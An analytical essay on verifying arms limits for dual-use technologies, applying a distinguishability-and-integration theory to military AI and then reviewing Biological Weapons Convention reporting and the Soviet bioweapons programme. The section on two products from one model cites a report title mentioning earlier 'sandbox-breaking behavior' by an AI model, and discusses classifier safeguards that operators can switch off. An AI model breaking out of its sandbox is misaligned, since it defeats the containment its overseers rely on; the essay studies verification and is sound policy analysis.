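Almost everything armies use has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose that two properties explain the difference.

The first property in the theory is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The tests are whether the two versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether armed forces deploy them in a recognisable pattern, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. The second property is integration, or how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which depends on its range of uses and how cheap it is to adopt. States need more monitoring when distinguishability is low, but monitoring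 does more damage when integration is high, because an inspector who comes to examine one thing will see many others. The theory therefore predicts that the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described will be worst when distinguishability is low and integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapon technologies. Some changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases.

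| | Niche technology | Highly integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. Two cases: long-range missiles from 1970, early space technology | Inspections are risky but less necessary. Sixteen cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Six cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone", where states need more inspection than they can tolerate. Five cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology from 1970 |

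Missiles changed position in this table between the 1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the Soviet missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and were still launched from well-known open sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that had stressed the growing differences between the rockets themselves, in reply to the usual explanation that satellites had improved.

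In space, by contrast, verification became harder. In the 1960s American analysts thought it would be extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty needed no inspectors. A decade later there were spacecraft that could dock with a satellite and either repair or wreck it. When the two sides discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures involved in inspection could create an unacceptable risk. Talks later in the decade also failed.

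Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, but the technology is isolated from most other military and economic activity, so a foreign inspector who visits a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military concern. They saw that inspections would reassure Moscow, and West Germany accepted them.

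The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case because it is a treaty in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their argument, saying that its verification problems left it flawed. This is slightly too convenient, since a theory is hard to refute if both the absence and the presence of a treaty count as support for it. Still, the history fits their argument fairly well, because states agreed on what to ban but could not agree on how to verify compliance.

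### Where AI belongs on the scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any sign of its end use hidden in opaque code. The technology will also be part of so many weapons and products that even a small disclosure could expose something else. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. Of the four claims, this would mean giving up on "no hostile capability" and concentrating on "no hostile use". They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

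A comparison with missiles supports the low score for distinguishability. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no comparable physical measurement for AI, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

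There is a reasonable case for placing at least some AI outside the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe left components and technologies that merely enable other weapons out of their data, and they call AI an enabling technology. They say that most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone and that no international agreement limits them, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. If states have more to gain from limiting AI, this record is a weak guide.

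The term AI also covers many technologies. Governments banned new states from acquiring nuclear weapons but allowed the production of fissile material under inspection, rather than trying to ban nuclear technology altogether. A specific use of AI, such as software with a role in launching nuclear weapons, is likewise a much narrower category than AI in general. Missiles became distinguishable partly because of where states chose to put them. States could similarly run their military AI in separate, declared data centres and let others examine the civilian ones.

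These arguments have limits. A missile silo takes a long time to build, but the operator of a civilian data centre could load a military model in an afternoon, so keeping military and civilian systems apart would not slow conversion. Inspection can also be intolerable even when the use is niche. The integration scale measures what inspectors might learn about other things, but states guard their nuclear command systems because the systems themselves are sensitive. On balance, general-purpose models seem to belong in the dead zone. A few narrow uses may be closer to nuclear material, which was difficult but possible to check.

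### One model, two products

A recent commercial release suggests that AI systems often contain no signs of their end use, in which case even an inspector with deep access could not find any.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen requests (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). They block most biology research, attempts to test a system's defences by breaking in, and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). When they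 block a request, a different Claude model answers it.

Suppose an inspector copied the weights from a server running Fable and from another running Mythos. The files should be identical, as Anthropic confirmed they were for the previous pair, versions 5.1. Comparing them would not show the inspector which server would write an exploit, or for whom. The inspector would also need the classifier settings, the list of approved customers and the records of what those customers asked for. A third set of permissions for the same model lets business customers outside the cybersecurity programme use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them.

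The permissions can also change while a model is on the market. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut biology blocks on an earlier version by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A change like this does not require new weights, so an inspector who had recorded the weights in July might have found nothing different in August.

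Weights are still useful evidence. They can identify a model, and examiners can run it to see what it can do. They also contain some restraints, such as trained refusals. During development Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and comparing weights might reveal that a server was running a model like that instead of the declared one. But Anthropic's classifiers and access rules are meant to restrain its customers. A rival state would worry more about whoever controls the servers, who can switch the classifiers off.

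### Four hard cases

A model that finds software vulnerabilities can be used purely for defence. Mozilla has spent 2026 using successive Claude models to harden its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery metrics, Pogorelec reports. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, the model rediscovered 89.6%. A state with such a model cannot claim that it lacks hostile capability, since a list of unpatched flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Fable 5.1 searched source code for flaws for any user but blocked riskier tasks. That may be a sensible limit for a company to set, but a government with its own hackers could write exploits for the listed flaws itself. The government would do better to promise to report the flaws it finds in widely used software to whoever maintains it. Other states could then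 see the fixes, but not any flaws the government had kept back.

Biological design tools raise the same problem earlier in the process. A tool might rank variants of a virus by how likely they are to escape human antibodies. A vaccine maker would use the ranking to decide which variants its next product should cover, and a weapons laboratory might try to build the variant at the top. Both could use the same model weights, make the same request and get the same answer. The law is clearer here than in the other cases, because developing a biological weapon is illegal whatever tools a state uses. The useful evidence is likely to come from what the organisation does next, so the general purpose criterion works better when applied to its laboratory work than to its use of the tool. An observer would want to know whether the organisation tests vaccine candidates and runs trials, and which viruses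 it makes and in what quantities.

A model that an army uses to send scarce trucks to the depots that need them most could rank targets with much the same calculation if someone replaced the trucks with missiles and the depots with enemy positions. Fujimoto and Benz describe command software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They also describe an American plan to connect forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, including nuclear command and control. AI would analyse incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. In a network like that, an observer learns very little from being told that one model is a logistics tool. The state would have to claim that the model's output never reaches anyone who selects targets, and an observer would need network plans and logs to check. Armed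 forces guard these closely, so this is probably the hardest of the four cases to verify.

The last case is a civilian model that a company supplies to a defence ministry. Under Fujimoto and Benz's definition, it counts as military AI even if the ministry only translates letters with it. They expect armed forces to add frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to their existing tools, since AI companies already have partnerships with defence contractors. Many governments' claims of "no military integration" would then be false, but a neighbour would learn little from this, because a ministry that drafts procurement forms with a chatbot is not necessarily preparing an attack. A list of excluded uses in the supply contract would be more informative, if someone could enforce it. The company can keep records and cut off access if the model stays on its servers, but if the ministry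 runs its own copy on a closed network, the company may know no more about its use than a foreign government does. A state that wanted to show restraint could leave the model on the company's servers, though few defence ministries would want a private firm to keep logs of their classified work.

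## What do states report under the Biological Weapons Convention, and who reports?

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have reported to one another on their biological work every year since 1987. They agreed to this at their Second Review Conference in September 1986, "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, a small UN office in Geneva funded by the parties, has run the exchange since 2007 and describes how it developed in *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

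Experts from 39 states met in spring 1987 to work out the details. They set a deadline of 15 October for the first returns and 15 April in every later year, with each return covering the previous calendar year. The UN Secretariat said the exchange would cost its regular budget nothing, but the parties never explicitly committed to paying for it themselves, so it remained unclear who would pay.

The original exchange covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, publication of research and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the Third Review Conference added biodefence programmes, legislation, past programmes and vaccine plants, along with a cover sheet. The Seventh, in 2011, dropped the form on contacts between scientists and trimmed or reworded some of the others. The forms have not changed since, so they predate CRISPR gene editing and AI models that can design a virus.

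Diplomats originally described the exchange as politically binding. The 1986 text says that parties "are to implement" it, and the Unit takes this to mean that every party should file each year, even if it has nothing to declare. But the treaty does not mention the exchange, and a state that files nothing faces no penalty. *BWC confidence building measures* reports that parties still disagree about whether they must take part or are only encouraged to.

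Daniel Feakes, the Unit's chief, told the parties in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) that their returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and cannot be used to assess compliance. He seems to reserve "declaration" for statements that a treaty requires. The returns are declarations in the ordinary sense, and three of the six forms have the word in their titles.

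### What each form covers

In the first part of Form A, a state lists the research centres and laboratories that meet very high safety standards for handling dangerous microbes, or that specialise in work directly related to the Convention. It gives the name, location and general activities of each. A high-security laboratory looks more suspicious if a neighbour discovers it by satellite than if the state has already listed it. The form leaves out ordinary laboratories with lower safety standards, although a weapons programme could do some of its work there.

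In August 2025, Belarus complained about a large biotechnology park that Lithuania was building, with laboratories secure enough for microbes that spread through the air. Belarus asked Lithuania to include the park in its returns and said it needed to be sure that no dual-use work was possible there. Lithuania, which filed every year from 2000 to 2021, could easily list the site, but no entry on a form could show that dual-use work was impossible in a modern biotechnology laboratory.

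The second part of Form A covers national biodefence programmes, whose research can look much like work on a weapon. A state that describes its programme openly gives others less reason to think it is hiding an offensive one. The form does not make clear whether civilian programmes count as well as military ones, and some parties have proposed new wording to settle this. There is also a gap in reporting on military biological work that states carry out in other countries. Russia says the states concerned now report nothing about this work, and it wants a separate form for it.

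Form B is for outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern in their type, development, place or timing. A strange outbreak may be the first sign other states see of an accident at a weapons laboratory. Western governments suspected such an accident when anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. A prompt and honest account of a natural outbreak could prevent that suspicion. However, each state judges for itself what is abnormal, and reports are due only once a year, so a state could report an outbreak from January 2025 as late as April 2026 and still be on time.

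On Form C, states describe how they encourage scientists to publish research related to the Convention in journals that other parties can read. This is meant to ease fears of secret research, and the former Form D, on visits and joint research between scientists, had a similar purpose. But a publication policy, or even a long list of papers, does not show what work a state has chosen not to publish.

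States use Form E to report laws, regulations and other measures, which help show whether a government could stop a company or private citizen from making or exporting a biological weapon. Parties have proposed adding short descriptions of what each measure does, as well as information on exports of genetically modified organisms and of genetic material from controlled microbes. Even with these additions, the form would not show whether anyone enforced the laws.

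Form F covers past offensive and defensive research programmes. An honest account of an old weapons programme helps others judge what the state learned from it and whether it has ended. The form does not cover current offensive programmes, which would violate the treaty and which no state would report.

Form G lists plants that make vaccines for people. These plants can grow microbes in bulk, so other states may wonder whether one could switch to making a weapon. The form omits animal vaccines, which Russia wants to add, and may miss a plant whose products only a foreign authority has licensed. It also omits factories that grow microbes to make other products, such as enzymes or pesticides.

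No form requires a state to give the quantity of any microbe or toxin it holds. This is a serious omission because the general purpose criterion depends partly on quantities. A state could truthfully report that a laboratory studies anthrax for defence without revealing how much the laboratory keeps.

### How a return reaches other states

Each government is supposed to name a national contact point, an official who prepares the return. By January 2022, 129 parties had done so. The Unit sends these officials a reminder three months before the April deadline. They then have to collect information from several places, since a defence ministry may know about biodefence, a health ministry about outbreaks, and universities and companies about their own laboratories. The *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), from the UN Office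 for Disarmament Affairs, gives them practical advice.

In late 2024 the Unit polled about 60 participants at a workshop for contact points. A third said preparing the return took more than two weeks, and another fifth said it took two weeks. Forty-two percent had been involved in the task for only one or two years, and almost half said they needed at least some guidance. Feakes presented these results in an August 2025 briefing, which is transcribed in *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025).

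Once the forms are ready, the official completes the cover sheet, Form 0, and marks any topic on which the state has nothing to declare or nothing new. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* explains that the official can upload the return as a PDF to an electronic portal after the government has requested a log-in by note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter. States may also send a paper copy. The Unit accepts late returns because it considers them much better than none.

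Most states email their returns as PDFs. Only 30 of the 102 returns received by mid-August 2025 came through the portal. That year, 67 states met the April deadline, up from 39 in 2020.

Until 2006, UN staff compiled the returns into a document, typically more than 1,000 pages long and in a mixture of six languages, and sent printed copies to the parties' missions in New York and Geneva. The current portal, which opened in March 2024, holds more than 2,300 searchable returns going back to 1987. All parties may read every return, but each state decides whether the public can read its own. By August 2025 the portal had more than 440 registered users from 126 parties, so about a third of the parties had nobody registered.

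States made 35–40% of returns public between 2017 and 2021. In August 2025 the share was 35%, or about 36 returns, so an independent researcher could read that year's return for fewer than one in five parties. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026), the portal's front page, lists every state that has filed in the current year, so outsiders can see that a state has filed even when they cannot read its return.

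There is no budget for translating returns. A state may write in any of the UN's six official languages. From 2017 to 2021, about two thirds of returns were in English, and most of the rest were in Spanish, French or Russian. The new portal offers machine translation, which should help, although in late 2023 the Unit planned to provide it only for public returns.

No one is required to analyse states' returns, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit has no mandate to do so. According to Feakes, the unit is also not allowed to assess whether the information is valid. It can publish basic statistics from the cover sheets, but these are unreliable because states interpret the boxes differently and some cover sheets do not match the forms they accompany.

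Other governments could do the analysis themselves, but in the workshop poll 29% of participants said they never looked at other states' returns, 30% said they hardly did, and only 7% said they read them regularly. Most participants were people who write returns, so the poll may have missed intelligence analysts who read them more closely. Still, 77% saw value in the parties discussing the returns together, which they do not do now.

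### How many states file

Participation has grown greatly since 1987, but not steadily. The table's figures for returns up to 2022 come from Feakes. The numbers of parties marked "about" are calculated from his rounded percentages and may be off by a few.

| Year | Returns | Parties | Share filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | about 106 | 16% |
| 1991 | 43 | about 119 | 36% |
| 1996 | 52 | about 137 | 38% |
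| 2003 | 35 | about 152 | 23% |
| 2006 | 58 | about 157 | 37% |
| 2011 | 69 | about 164 | 42% |
| 2016 | 83 | about 173 | 48% |
| 2020 | 86 | about 183 | 47% |
| 2021 | 94 | 183 | 51% |
| 2022 | 99 | about 184 | 54% |
| 2023 | 106 | 185 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025 (to 12 September) | 108 | 189 | 57% |

On 30 November 2023 the BWC Implementation Support Unit announced that it had received 100 returns in a single year for the first time, according to *Confidence-building and transparency* (2023) by BWPP, a network that monitors the Convention. Late returns raised the total to 106 (CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, 2025). The number of parties has also risen, with Tuvalu and Micronesia becoming the 186th and 187th in the summer of 2024 (CBW Events, 2024). The September 2025 figures are from the Unit's background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of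 the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025), in which it expected the year to set another record.

Talks on a verification system broke down in 2001, but that alone does not explain the low point in 2003, because returns had been falling since 1996, while the talks were still going on. The recovery is also difficult to attribute to one cause, since returns had already climbed from 35 to 58 before the Unit began work and started sending reminders.

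Training probably contributed a good deal to the more recent growth. Between 2022 and August 2025 the Unit held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 parties, and the number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. Feakes credits this outreach and greater interest among the parties. He warns that the gains could be reversed, because voluntary contributions pay for much of the work.

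Nine states filed every year from 1987 to 2023: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has filed every year since 1989. By 2021, North Korea had filed only once, in 1990. Regular filing does not prove compliance, since the Soviet Union filed in the early years while running a secret weapons programme.

The overall participation rate gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. Many of the states that had never filed by 2021 were small or poor countries, such as Botswana, Samoa and Guyana, that few governments suspect of building biological weapons. Ten more returns from such states would raise the rate by about five percentage points but do little to calm fears between the major powers. Those powers already file, so it matters more whether their returns are correct and complete.

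### Why many states do not file

The Unit has little direct evidence about motives because states that never file have rarely explained why, but its trainers hear about practical obstacles. Some contact points lack technical knowledge, time or staff. Others have no legal authority to demand information from another ministry or a private laboratory, and some countries have no system for compiling the answers.

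Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that many small states lack lasting technical capacity rather than political will. This is plausible for a country where the same official may handle several treaties. A fortnight's work each year is easy for a large foreign ministry to manage but can burden a small one, especially if the person who learned how to do it moves to another post.

Governments may also see little benefit in reporting. BWPP points out that the parties have never agreed on how they might use the information, and suggests that this may keep the number of returns low. The most tangible benefit may be domestic, because preparing a return makes a government find out which relevant laboratories and activities it has on its territory, and brings together officials who would not normally discuss them.

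Fear of exposure is harder to document, since few governments would admit to it, but there are some hints. When the parties discussed incomplete first returns in 2012 and 2013, they specified that a "less than perfect" return should have no negative consequences, which suggests that some states worried about criticism. In 2025 Bhutan asked that any analysis of the returns focus on learning instead of measuring compliance. The preference for restricted returns also suggests this fear, although a state may restrict a return to protect its laboratories from terrorists or thieves.

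For these reasons, a state's failure to file is only weak evidence of bad intentions. It counted against a state in the earlier Bayes example only because nearly all peaceful states filed. Under the convention, about four in ten parties do not file, and many of them seem to lack staff. A well-resourced state that suddenly stopped filing would be more worrying.

### Partial returns and longer forms

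Japan and some other parties promote a step-by-step approach to make a first return easier. The working paper *Step-by-step approach in CBM participation* (Australia, Canada, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, Republic of Korea and Switzerland, 2013) put forward this approach, in which a state starts with whichever forms it can complete and adds others in later years. For example, it might list its laws on Form E in the first year and report on its laboratories in the second.

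This seems sensible, because the first return is usually the hardest and states that submit one often continue. Germany, Panama and Bhutan spoke in favour of it in 2025, and the United Kingdom noted that the portal already allows it. The drawback is that the number of returns may rise while some contain little information. Feakes found that some states completed every form, others sent only new information, and a few sent a general statement with no forms. A state can take part by reporting its laws but not its biodefence programme, which leaves a suspicious neighbour's main doubt unaddressed.

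Britain, by contrast, would ask for more information. It would simplify the cover sheet but expand the forms on laboratories, legislation and vaccine plants. CBW Events notes that extra requirements might reduce the number of returns, while simpler forms might make the information less valuable. An earlier working paper urged parties to refine the existing forms without adding much to the burden. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the parties were still arguing in August 2026 over how to handle proposed changes.

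Judging by past revisions, the length of the forms seems to affect how many states report less than either side might expect. After the 1991 expansion, returns fell from 43 that year to 39 in 1993, then rose to 51 in 1995. After the forms were trimmed in 2011, returns fell from 69 to 65 in two years, then rose to 72 in 2014. Two revisions are too few to settle the matter, especially as new states were joining throughout. But the 1991 expansion added new subjects without causing a lasting fall in returns, so the parties could probably add a few questions about quantities or animal vaccines without deterring many states from reporting, particularly if they also paid for training.

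## Have the biological reports given anyone grounds for confidence?

The Soviet Union's first return, filed on 13 October 1987, listed five military laboratories. Throughout Mikhail Gorbachev's years in power, Soviet returns described the country's biological work as purely defensive, while the government ran a secret weapons programme whose research arm was at least ten times the size of the American one at its peak. This is the most severe test the exchange has faced, and the evidence that has emerged since makes it one of the best documented.

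### The programme behind the Soviet returns

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons work. Arkady Shevchenko, who advised the Soviet foreign minister and later defected, said the military told the diplomats to go ahead and sign because nobody would know without international controls (quoted in Leitenberg, 1996, *Biological Weapons Arms Control*).

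The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. At least seven or eight standby plants could together have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

Layers of cover stories hid the institutes' purpose even from their own staff. In a 2013 presentation at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg described three levels. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, which was partly true. Many employees heard that it worked on defence against biological attack. Only those with a special clearance learned officially that the work was offensive. At Vector, the main virus institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. One senior scientist thought that anyone who worked there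 must have guessed.

### An outbreak and its explanation

The first public sign of trouble was the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1979. Estimates of the deaths range from 64 to 300, according to Chas Bartolome (2022). In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow whether the outbreak pointed to a violation of the Convention. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten tainted meat, and the news agency TASS accused Washington of trying to spur the arms race, according to documents at the National Security Archive. The meat explanation was not absurd, because anthrax was endemic in the area and people do catch it from infected animals. Soviet officials were still presenting it in Geneva and the United States between 1986 and 1988.

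After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian and American researchers spent two years interviewing survivors and studying public health records. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that they traced 68 deaths to anthrax spores that had escaped from a military laboratory. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The exchange of returns began too late to cover the outbreak, but a return would probably not have helped. Governments give their own account on the form for unusual outbreaks, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Investigators settled the matter by establishing where the victims had been and how the anthrax had entered their bodies, and they needed access to the city for both.

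American intelligence had meanwhile concluded that the Soviet effort was offensive. In a Cold War assessment, the Pentagon's DIA judged its size and scope larger than protective or peaceful work could reasonably justify. The DIA was applying the general purpose criterion to quantities, which states are not asked to report in their returns.

### What Moscow told the other parties

At the 1986 conference that created the exchange, the Soviet ambassador said his country had no biological weapons and did no research to produce them. Two months later the Politburo was discussing how to destroy its stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme. The officials called the subject "Special Problems" in their papers.

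The 1987 Soviet return gave the locations of five Defence Ministry laboratories, in Leningrad, Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. All five were real, and several were central to the weapons programme. The 1989 return and a defector's account that year revealed a second network, which included Biopreparat's main institutes. An attentive reader could therefore have learned where much of the work took place. The stated purpose of the work was false, and nothing on the forms allowed a reader to check it.

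In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He spent months describing the programme to British and American officials, and in the spring of 1990 the two governments privately asked Moscow to end it. Biopreparat and the Soviet military-industrial commission wrote the reply themselves. When Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, brought it to the Foreign Ministry, Deputy Minister Viktor Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

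British and American leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme, according to Leitenberg, but he denied it each time. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, conceded in January 1992 that there had been "a lag in implementing" the Convention, and in April he banned further violations by decree.

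### The 1992 return and what remains in dispute

The parties had just added Form F, on past programmes, so Russia's return for 1992 was the first in which it had to describe the Soviet programme. Russia declared past offensive work, but Leitenberg reports that American officials complained that the return was in some respects a step backwards from the Soviet Union's 1988 submission. He also reports that Russia's 1994 return added nothing to the one for 1992. In a separate statement with Britain and the United States in September 1992, Russia confirmed that it had dismantled "experimental" production lines. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had put in charge of the clean-up, said that there had never been any stockpiles. Leitenberg's later evidence from Soviet officials and Central Committee papers contradicts his claim.

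Russia has since moved further from the admission. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that officials under Vladimir Putin have described the Soviet programme as strictly defensive. Moscow has thus denied, admitted and again denied a former weapons programme, although Russia has filed a return every year.

The scale of the programme is also uncertain. In 1993 Russia listed twelve sites with a total of at least 6,000 staff. American intelligence then counted up to 20 known or suspected weapons sites, and its estimate of the workforce in 1994 ranged from 6,500 to 25,000. Leitenberg took the width of that range as a sign of how little anyone knew. Biopreparat also made civilian products, and nobody outside has established what share of its staff did banned work. Zilinskas adds that the civilian scientists who later talked had not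 been cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

The most serious open question is whether Russia ever fully closed the programme. Three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014. RFE/RL reported that the US State Department has accused Russia of still running an offensive programme, and that the Russian Foreign Ministry replied that Russia strictly observes the Convention. Leitenberg and Zilinskas both point to a 2012 list of tasks in which Putin mentioned weapons based on "genetic" principles, but one word in a list is weak evidence of a programme. The closed laboratories are a better reason for doubt, although a suspicious military might also hide a defensive programme.

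There is little sign that the Soviet returns gave the West false confidence. Every year since 1984, the United States had accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention, and it went on doing so after the returns began. Arms control experts had largely assumed that biological warfare was a thing of the past, but they had based that assumption on the treaty itself, long before any state submitted a return. Smaller states without spies or satellites may have been easier to mislead.

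### Secret work on defence

Honest statements about biological work can also fail to build confidence. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stockpile by 1972 and converted its facilities. It invited Soviet ministers to come and look, but they were dismissive. Soviet intelligence seems never to have believed that the American programme had ended.

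The United States bore some of the blame for the mistrust. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information through a double agent, and after the United States renounced biological weapons they used him to suggest that a covert American programme continued. Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but doubts that it changed Soviet policy. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, and Soviet intelligence could not find a possible site for such a programme in the United States. American spending on biological defence research rose by more than 500% between 1980 and 1986, and some Americans asked whether the work was still defensive.

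In September 2001, American journalists revealed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ plant from equipment bought on the open market, to find out whether terrorists could do the same. The third project was a plan to recreate an anthrax strain genetically engineered by Russian scientists and to test whether the vaccine for American soldiers worked against it. The United States had not mentioned the bomblet or the plant in its returns.

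The wording of the form gives a fairly strong case that the reports should have given grounds for confidence. The United Nations (2012) version requires a state to provide detailed information on its biodefence programme, including summaries of the objectives and costs of work by contractors and in other facilities. The longer questions about individual sites apply only to those that devote a "substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence, a loophole that might exempt a small temporary plant. But that threshold doesn't apply to the summary of the programme as a whole.

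The case for secrecy is that a published list of tests can show an enemy which attacks a country fears and which of its defences may fail. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) described American anxiety that even the mild checks in a draft verification agreement would expose US biodefence work. The Bush administration had just rejected that agreement. The risk of exposing weaknesses is a good reason to withhold the results of a vaccine test, but a weaker reason to withhold a project's existence and purpose, which is roughly what the form covers.

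The projects' legality is a separate matter. The American government maintained that all three were defensive and therefore allowed. But Hunger and Isla (2006) argue in *Confidence-building needs transparency* that work on biological munitions can never count as peaceful. On their view, building a copy of a bomblet is a violation even if the builder only wants to learn how to defend against it.

Other governments said little in public, but one European official warned that the revelations would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (2001). That may have been the more lasting harm, because such work was spreading. Hunger and Isla count 12 declared biodefence programmes in 1992 and 21 in 2003.

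### The laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, two weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the UN Security Council that the United States had been running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had in fact paid for work in the laboratories, through a programme that began by helping former Soviet republics secure or dismantle old weapons sites. Russia cited an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes, the destruction of microbe samples as its troops advanced, and documents that it said came from the laboratories.

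The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories tracked human and animal disease, and that destroying samples in a war zone was a safety measure. Parachini (2022) adds that the laboratories had worked openly with the World Health Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health. Russian scientists had visited them and never reported anything like what Moscow was alleging. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

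Russia then invoked Article V of the Convention. *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022) explains that this article lets a party ask for clarification of a matter that worries it by sending a request to the treaty's three depositary governments. These are Russia, Britain and the United States, so the depositaries included both the accuser and one of the accused. The parties met in Geneva in August and September 2022, in only the second formal consultative meeting in the Convention's history. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions at length, but the parties reached no consensus on the outcome.

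In October Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council that the data gave "evidence of non-compliance by the American and Ukrainian sides", according to a digest from the Indian research institute IDSA (2022). Russia asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

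Earlier reports seem to have helped neither side much. All three governments had filed returns, and Ukraine had stated from 1997 that it had no biodefence programme. But the forms leave out military work abroad, so there was no established record of the American projects, and Russia could present this gap as concealment. A fuller record would have made that charge harder to sustain, but it could not have disproved a claim about secret intentions. A government that wanted to make the accusation for wartime propaganda would probably have made it anyway.

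The Soviet Union accused the United States of biological attacks for decades, most famously during the Korean War, and Soviet documents from 1953 show that those charges were fraudulent. Confidence-building measures should therefore help expose a guilty state and give an innocent one evidence to cite in its defence.

### How accurate are the returns?

Hunger and Isla found almost no analyses of whether states' biological reports were comprehensive, and existing studies mostly measure whether states completed the forms. About half of the reports for 1991 and between 15% and 25% of those for other years were incomplete, according to an article from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Spain left out the funding of its biodefence facilities, Italy listed vaccine plants without naming the diseases, and Japan did not submit its reports for 1994 and 1996 until 1998.

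Such gaps are probably due to carelessness more often than bad intent, but they make the figures hard to use. Between 1994 and 2003, for example, 22 states declared 57 laboratories at the highest level of biological containment. They listed 43 as existing in 1994 and only 32 in 2003. Eleven laboratories may have closed, or some may still have been operating in countries that had stopped reporting them, since fewer states filed returns in 2003.

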